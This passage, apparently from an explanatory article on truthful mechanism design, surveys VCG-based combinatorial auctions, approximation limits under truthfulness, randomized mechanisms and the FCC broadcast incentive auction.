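where wᵢ(x) is the value that bidder i reports, each aᵢ is a positive weight and a₀(x) is a bonus for the outcome itself. A government might count a small company's bids double, for example, or favor outcomes that keep some spectrum in reserve. With suitably scaled payments, each bidder's utility is this weighted sum, measured with the bidder's true value, divided by aᵢ, plus a constant. Exact maximization is therefore truthful. But the same proof applies with weighted welfare in place of welfare, so a suboptimal algorithm must again optimize perfectly over its range.

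The theorem covers mechanisms with VCG payments or their weighted version, not all truthful mechanisms. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that affine maximizers are the only truthful mechanisms when there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may have any values for them. His theorem doesn't apply to combinatorial auctions, where bidders' values are restricted because they care only about their own items. The greedy auction for single-minded bidders avoids the problem by using different payments. Nisan and Ronen also cite 2003 work by Bartal, Gonen and Nisan, who found a few truthful combinatorial auctions that are not affine maximizers.

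Dobzinski and Nisan extended the theorem to other settings, including auctions of identical items and auctions in which each extra item is worth less to a bidder the more they already have. Their proof works wherever ties are rare and suitable valuations zᵢ exist. If values have an upper limit, a bidder may be unable to value a share of y highly enough for the proof to work. Nisan and Ronen left that case open, along with randomized algorithms.

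### Accepting some incentive to lie

A seller might settle for an auction in which lying brings little profit, but a nearly optimal algorithm doesn't guarantee this. A bidder can gain at most the difference between the highest possible welfare and what the algorithm obtains, yet even a small fraction of total welfare can be a large sum for one bidder. If the highest possible welfare is $1 billion and the algorithm falls 3 percent short, a single lie could be worth up to $30 million.

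VCG payments are also differences between large totals, so small errors in the totals can distort them badly. Nisan cites the US Federal Communications Commission's auction to buy back spectrum from television broadcasters, where the commission's programs provably reached 97 percent efficiency, but combining them with the VCG formula gave nonsensical results, including negative payments. In *Average-case analysis of VCG with approximate resource allocation algorithms*, Vorobeychik and Engel develop ways to compute or estimate an upper bound on the incentive to misreport.

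Another approach is to make profitable lies hard to find. Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, showed that two changes to a polynomial-time allocation algorithm are enough to make finding one NP-hard, even for a bidder who knows all the other bids. When all bidders are single-minded, the changes are to grant any leftover bid that conflicts with no winner, and to switch to a single bid if it is worth more than the whole allocation. Neither change reduces welfare. Their proof shows that a bidder who could always find a profitable lie could also solve winner determination. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and profitable lies may be easy to find in typical auctions. Sanghvi and Parkes acknowledge that their guarantee is much weaker than truthfulness.

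### The second chance mechanism

Nisan and Ronen's remedy, the second chance mechanism, builds on the utility formula. If bidders lie only to correct the algorithm's mistakes, the seller can let them make the corrections openly. Each bidder reports a valuation and may also submit an appeal, a short program that takes everyone's reports as input and suggests different ones to try. The seller runs the algorithm on the actual reports and on each suggestion, keeps the outcome with the highest welfare according to the actual reports, and sets payments by the VCG formula.

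In the single-item example, Alice could report $2 million honestly and submit an appeal that lowers her bid to $1.5 million. The algorithm would give the item to Bob in the first run and to Alice in the second, and the seller would keep the second result. Nisan and Ronen describe a case where the benefit of an appeal is less certain. A bidder values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each, and has noticed that the algorithm often does better when the bid omits the single-item values. Omitting them would sometimes make the outcome worse, but an appeal lets the seller run the algorithm on both bids and keep the better result. If all bidders are honest, welfare is never lower than the algorithm alone would achieve.

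With an imperfect algorithm, an honest bidder can lose money, as Red did when paying 11 for an item worth 10. To prevent this, Nisan and Ronen also run the algorithm with each bidder left out in turn and add the resulting allocations to the candidates. In Red's auction, this adds the allocation with the highest welfare, which gives both items to Green. Red then wins nothing and pays nothing. The formula still has odd effects. Blue also wins nothing but receives 9 from the seller, because the others obtain a welfare of 19 with Blue present and would obtain only 10 without Blue, when the greedy rule would serve only Red.

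The second chance mechanism is not truthful in the usual sense. Nisan and Ronen instead call an action feasibly truthful if the bidder reports honestly and knows of no situation in which a different action would be better. A better action may exist, as long as the bidder cannot identify it when choosing what to submit.

They proved that a bidder has a feasibly truthful action if two conditions hold. First, the bidder's knowledge must concern only the algorithm, not the appeals that others might submit. Second, the time limit for appeals must be long enough to run the bidder's own calculations. The bidder can then write an appeal that computes the lie they would have told, tests it and returns it if it helps. The seller uses the bidder's real valuation to compare the honest outcome with all those the lie could have produced, then chooses among them. Lying directly therefore cannot do better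 in any situation that the bidder has considered.

This guarantee depends on what bidders know. A bidder who can predict the others' appeals might find a false report that makes those appeals work better, and would then have a reason to lie. The result extends to bidders who consider a limited number of possible appeals, but the mechanism must allow more computing time. If a bidder considers on the order of n^d appeals, for some fixed d, the time limit must grow as n^(2d). When the full paper appeared in 2007, nobody had tested the mechanism, and Nisan and Ronen called for experiments to check whether bidders would be honest.

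## How much welfare a truthful and feasible mechanism can secure, 2006 to 2026

Nisan and Ronen's theorem implies that a seller who wants both VCG payments and full truthfulness must optimize exactly over a restricted range of outcomes. The amount of welfare lost depends on the range. Since 2006, researchers have found nearly optimal ranges for several kinds of auction and studied whether mechanisms with other payments, or with some randomness, can do better.

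### Identical items

The welfare lost by requiring truthfulness is easiest to measure when all m items are identical and bidders care only about how many they get. Since m may be in the millions, a feasible mechanism must run in time polynomial in the number of bidders, n, and in log m, which is roughly the number of digits in m. If bidders were honest, such a mechanism could come within any factor above 1 of the maximum welfare. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, showed that feasible VCG-based mechanisms can reach a factor of 2 and no better.

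Their mechanism splits the items into n² equal bundles, plus one bundle for any remainder, and allocates only whole bundles. With 10 bidders and a million items, there are 100 bundles of 10,000. The seller finds the best allocation by adding one bidder at a time and recording the most welfare each number of bundles can produce.

To see why this secures half the maximum welfare, suppose bidder j gets the most items in the optimal division, at least m/n of them. If j accounts for at least half the welfare, the seller can give everything to j. Otherwise, the seller can give j nothing and round every other bidder's share up to whole bundles. The rounding uses at most m/n extra items, which can come from j's share. The other bidders account for more than half the welfare, and none of them is worse off.

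No feasible VCG-based mechanism does better, because its range must omit some division of the items. Suppose there are two bidders and the range omits the division that gives s items to the first and m − s to the second. If the first bidder values s or more items at 1, the second values m − s or more at 1, and both value smaller amounts at 0, the best welfare is 2 but the mechanism obtains at most 1. A mechanism whose range included every division would have to optimize exactly, which requires even two bidders to exchange a number of bits proportional to m.

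The factor of 2 applies when bidders may have any values for any quantities. If each bidder submits a short list of quantities and prices, a truthful VCG-based mechanism can reach any fixed factor above 1, but its running time grows exponentially as the factor approaches 1. Dobzinski and Nisan left open whether payments other than VCG's could achieve a factor below 2 for unrestricted values. They cannot when there are two bidders and the mechanism must sell every item.

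### Selling in chunks

When the items differ, the seller can group them into k chunks and allocate only whole chunks. A bidder can then receive only 2^k bundles, so the seller can ask for the value of each one and find the best allocation of the chunks. If k is log m (logarithms here are to base 2), the seller asks each bidder m questions. Ron Holzman and three colleagues showed in 2004 that such a mechanism achieves a factor of m/√k. No single grouping can guarantee a better factor, because items that should go to different bidders may be in the same chunk.

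Qiu and Weinberg improved the factor to the order of m/k by using many groupings. The seller finds the best allocation under each grouping and keeps the best overall. A random grouping into ten chunks puts ten particular items into ten different chunks with probability 10!/10^10, or about 1 in 2,756. A long enough list of random groupings separates every small set of items, and when k is about log m, the list still has polynomial length.

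The proof divides the bidders by how many items they receive in the optimal allocation. Fewer than m/(2k) bidders receive more than 2k items each, so giving everything to one of them can secure at least 2k/m of their combined value. The other bidders can form at most m/(2k) teams, each with no more than 4k items. One team accounts for at least 2k/m of these bidders' combined value, and some grouping separates all its items, so the seller can give its members exactly what they receive in the optimal allocation. The better of the two options secures at least k/m of the maximum welfare.

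With polynomial communication, this gives a factor of order m/log m, and Qiu and Weinberg proved that no maximal-in-range mechanism can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They divide the m items into bundles of k/2 and consider 2m/k bidders, each of whom wants a different bundle and values it at 1. To achieve a factor of m/k, the mechanism must satisfy at least two bidders however the items are divided into bundles. The range must therefore contain, for some two bidders and some set of about k items, every division of those items between the two. Optimizing exactly over these divisions requires communication exponential in k.

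If bidders were honest, a factor of about √m would be possible for m items. For 1,024 items, ignoring constants, that factor is 32, compared with about 102 with many groupings and 324 with one grouping. Auctioning the whole set to one bidder can give a factor as high as 1,024. Giving some bidders or outcomes more weight, as affine maximizers do, does not improve the guarantee.

### Three measures of cost

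Truthful mechanisms outside the maximal-in-range family might still beat m/log m. Whether they can depends on how one measures cost:

- **Computation.** Each bidder has a compact description of their valuation, such as a short program, and the mechanism must run in polynomial time. Qiu and Weinberg proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism beats m/log m by more than a constant. They assume the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which holds that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem in logic.
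- **Value queries.** The seller may ask only what particular bundles are worth, and the cost is the number of questions. Here m/log m is the best possible factor without any unproved assumption, even for a deterministic algorithm with honest bidders.
- **Communication.** Bidders may send any messages, and only their total length counts. In this case, m/log m is known to be optimal among maximal-in-range mechanisms, but not among all deterministic truthful ones.

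The greedy auction's factor of √m doesn't contradict these limits, because it covers only single-minded bidders.

### Two meanings of honesty

The answer to the communication question depends on what truthfulness means in an auction with several rounds. Bidders cannot react to one another in a sealed-bid auction, but they can when bids are announced in turn. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) gives the example of a second-price auction run this way. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 10, and the others plan to bid 9 if they hear a bid of exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. The first bidder wins with either an honest bid or a bid of 11, but pays 9 after the honest bid and nothing after the bid of 11.

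The others would have no reason to follow their plan if they were reporting their own values. If they bid what the item is worth to them, the first bidder cannot gain by lying. Honesty is then an ex-post equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each bidder as long as the others follow the protocol honestly, whatever their values are. A stronger requirement is that honesty be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best even if the others behave strangely or spitefully. Most work on communication requires only an ex-post equilibrium.

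Qiu proved in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (October 2026) that a factor of m/log m is optimal under the stronger requirement. The result covers deterministic mechanisms with polynomial communication that never charge honest bidders more than their value or pay bidders to take part. Dobzinski and colleagues had already ruled out any factor of m^(1−ε) for fixed ε > 0. Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism matches Qiu's lower bound, and it meets the stronger requirement because bidders can answer all its questions at once.

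The two requirements differ most for gross substitutes valuations. A bidder has such a valuation if raising the prices of some items never makes the bidder drop an item whose price has not changed. Someone who wants just one of several apartments qualifies, as does someone who values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Someone who wants a pair of gloves does not, because a higher price for the left glove may make them give up the right one too.

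With gross substitutes, the seller can find the exact optimum using polynomial communication, so VCG is feasible and honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. But a full valuation may be too long to report in a sealed bid, so the seller has to question bidders over several rounds. Dobzinski and colleagues showed that exact optimization becomes infeasible if honesty must be a dominant strategy. Qiu showed that, under the same requirement, the approximation factor of any feasible deterministic mechanism must grow at least in proportion to (m/log m)^(1/7), where m is the number of items. This bound grows without limit, but slowly, and is only about 5 for a million items if constants are ignored.

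Both proofs use rivals who react to earlier messages. Suppose a bidder can send message X or message Y, where Y is honest. If a rival plans to help the bidder after X and hurt the bidder after Y, lying becomes profitable. The mechanism can prevent this only by guaranteeing the bidder a good result after Y or by making the rival commit before hearing the message. In either case, later rounds can make little use of earlier messages, so the mechanism can do little better than one in which each bidder sends one message.

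Qiu then constructs auctions in which one message from each bidder is not enough. In each group of bidders, one bidder highly values a particular bundle, but the bidders cannot tell which of the exponentially many bundles on their lists is the important one. A message of polynomial length is too short to describe the whole list.

Under the weaker requirement, nobody has proved that a deterministic truthful mechanism for general valuations must do worse than an algorithm that assumes honest bidders. The best possible approximation factor could be anywhere between √m and m/log m. A mechanism that improved on m/log m by more than a constant factor would need several rounds and more than value queries, and it could not be maximal-in-range. Under the hypothesis above, it would also take more than polynomial time.

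The known lower bounds concern special cases. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, examine a bound for auctions that mix single-minded bidders with bidders who have no complements. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication beats a factor of 1 + √3, about 2.73, when there are at least three bidders. If the number of bidders grows no faster than log m, an algorithm with honest bidders achieves a factor of 2, so requiring truthfulness worsens the achievable guarantee. When both kinds of bidder are numerous, however, Qiu and colleagues found that no algorithm with polynomial communication can guarantee any fixed factor below 3, even if all bidders are honest, so the 2.73 bound does not show that truthfulness worsens the guarantee in that case.

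### What randomness gains

A randomized mechanism can be truthful in two ways. It is universally truthful if honesty is optimal even for a bidder who knows how the random choices will turn out. It is truthful in expectation if honesty maximizes a bidder's average utility over those choices, which gives only risk-neutral bidders a reason to be honest.

Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, found a general way to achieve truthfulness in expectation. The seller first solves winner determination as a linear program that allows fractional allocations. Because the program is solved exactly, VCG payments make the fractional auction truthful. The seller can't deliver half a license but can use a lottery to give a bidder a 50% chance of receiving a whole one.

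The fractional optimum may be higher than the welfare any real allocation, or any lottery over real allocations, can achieve. Lavi and Swamy therefore divide every fraction by a constant α, which must be at least the largest possible ratio between the best fractional welfare and the best real welfare. As *Truthful Assignment without Money* (2010) explains, a suitable approximation algorithm can then turn the reduced fractions into a lottery over real allocations. Lavi and Swamy also divide the payments by α. Each bidder's expected utility is then 1/α of its value in the fractional auction, so truthful bidding remains optimal.

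For example, suppose one bidder wants items a and b, another wants b and c, and a third wants a and c, and each values their pair at 1. Any two pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win and real welfare is at most 1, but giving each bidder half of their pair produces a fractional welfare of 1.5. With α = 1.5, each bidder wins with probability one third. The VCG payments are zero, because the other two bidders' fractional welfare is 1 with or without the third. A bidder who claimed a value above 2 would win with probability two thirds, but their expected payment would also be two thirds, so their expected utility would fall from one third to zero. After such a claim, the lottery would leave all three items unsold a third of the time, which the seller must accept to keep the probabilities in the right proportion.

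For general valuations, this method achieves a factor of order √m, the same as when bidders are honest. Its standard form relies on the ellipsoid method, a linear-programming algorithm that is slow in practice. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that a 2006 mechanism achieves the same factor while making honesty a dominant strategy for every outcome of the random choices. No deterministic mechanism can do this, so randomness has a proven advantage under the stronger requirement.

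The gains are larger for bidders without complements. A valuation is subadditive if, whenever a bundle is split in two, the values of the parts add up to at least the value of the whole. XOS valuations are a smaller class that includes gross substitutes. An XOS bidder has several lists of item values and values a bundle at its highest total on any one list. The table shows the best known factors with polynomial communication, ignoring constants in the entries that grow with m.

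| Valuations | Honest bidders | Deterministic, truthful | Randomized, universally truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | √m | m/log m | √m |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) | (log log m)³ |
| XOS | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 | √(m/log m) | log log m |

Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020) obtained the factor of (log log m)³ in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, along with (log log m)² for XOS bidders. Their mechanisms sell items at fixed prices to bidders who arrive one at a time and buy whatever they like best from the items that remain. Bidders can't influence their own prices, so honesty is optimal, but the seller needs to find good prices without knowing the bidders' values.

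Assadi and colleagues find the prices by binary search. The seller first takes a random half of the bidders. With probability one half, the seller holds a second-price auction among them for the whole set of items and stops. Otherwise, the highest value that any of them places on the whole set determines the scale of the prices, and these bidders take no part in the search. With 1,024 items, each item has 32 candidate prices, and the seller divides the remaining bidders at random into six groups. The first group faces the middle price for every item. If an item sells, the seller discards the lower half of its candidate prices, and otherwise the upper half. The next four groups repeat this step, which leaves one price per item for the sixth. Only one of the six rounds, chosen at random in advance, is a real sale.

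This method requires bidders to find their favorite bundle at given prices, which may itself be computationally hard. If the seller can ask only for the values of particular bundles, no truthful mechanism with polynomially many questions comes close to these factors. The factors also describe growth for very large m. With 1,024 items, the constants in the proof reduce the guarantee to at most 1/576 of the maximum welfare, although actual results could be much better.

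In *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (October 2026), Rubinstein and Singla reduced the XOS factor to the order of log log m by looking for random prices at which each item sells about half the time. If the seller has a few samples from the distributions of the bidders' values, the same approach gives a factor just above 2. That is the best possible when bidders arrive one at a time in a fixed order, even with a single item and no incentive to lie.

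Without such samples, a constant factor is known only in narrower cases. *Optimal Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Rounding* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2014) gives a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and secures a fraction 1 − 1/e of the maximum welfare, about 63 percent, when valuations are weighted sums of gross substitutes valuations. No one yet knows whether a universally truthful mechanism can achieve a constant factor for all XOS or subadditive bidders.

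### The broadcast incentive auction

The US Federal Communications Commission faced these limits in its incentive auction, which ran for 13 months in 2016 and 2017. The commission bought broadcasting rights from television stations and moved the remaining stations into fewer channels, which freed airwaves for other uses. Stations that would interfere with each other cannot share a channel, so choosing the stations to buy out is a hard packing problem.

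VCG would buy out the lowest-value set of stations whose removal leaves a workable packing. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) gives the payment to each of these stations as the other stations' total value in the optimal packing, minus their total value in the best packing that keeps that station on the air. The commission's programs could guarantee only near-optimal packings, which are not accurate enough for this formula.

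The commission instead used a descending clock auction, offering each station a high price and then lowering it step by step. A station that refused an offer kept its right to broadcast. Before lowering a station's offer, the commission used a program to check whether that station could still fit alongside those that had already refused. If not, the commission bought the station out at the current offer.

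This works much like the greedy auction. If all stations receive the same offers, those with the highest values refuse first and so claim channels first, and the auction never reverses a decision. The final offer a station receives is its critical value, here the highest price it could have demanded and still been bought out. An owner with one station therefore does best to stay in the auction until the offer falls to the station's true value.

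Suppose only one channel remains for stations A, B and C, which value staying on the air at 10, 19 and 8. B interferes with both A and C, but A and C don't interfere with each other. If all three stations get equal offers, B refuses at 19, and the commission must buy out A and C for 19 each, or 38 in total. VCG would buy out the same two stations for 11 and 9.

The commission scaled its offers by a score for each station. If each station's score in this example is the number of stations it interferes with, the commission always offers B twice as much as A or C. When the offers to A and C reach 10, A refuses. B no longer fits, so the commission buys it out for 20, and C later stays on the air too. The cost falls from 38 to 20, but the value lost rises from 18 to 19.

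*Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found the same trade-off in simulations of the real auction. The clock auction was very efficient compared with VCG when judged only on which stations it bought out. The commission's scores greatly reduced payments to broadcasters but also made the auction somewhat less efficient.

The clock auction has to solve an NP-hard problem to check whether a station fits. But if the program finds no packing in time, the commission treats the station as one that doesn't fit and buys it out, and the owner still has no reason to lie. These failures raise the commission's spending and reduce welfare, and in the simulations both effects were large when the checking program was poor.
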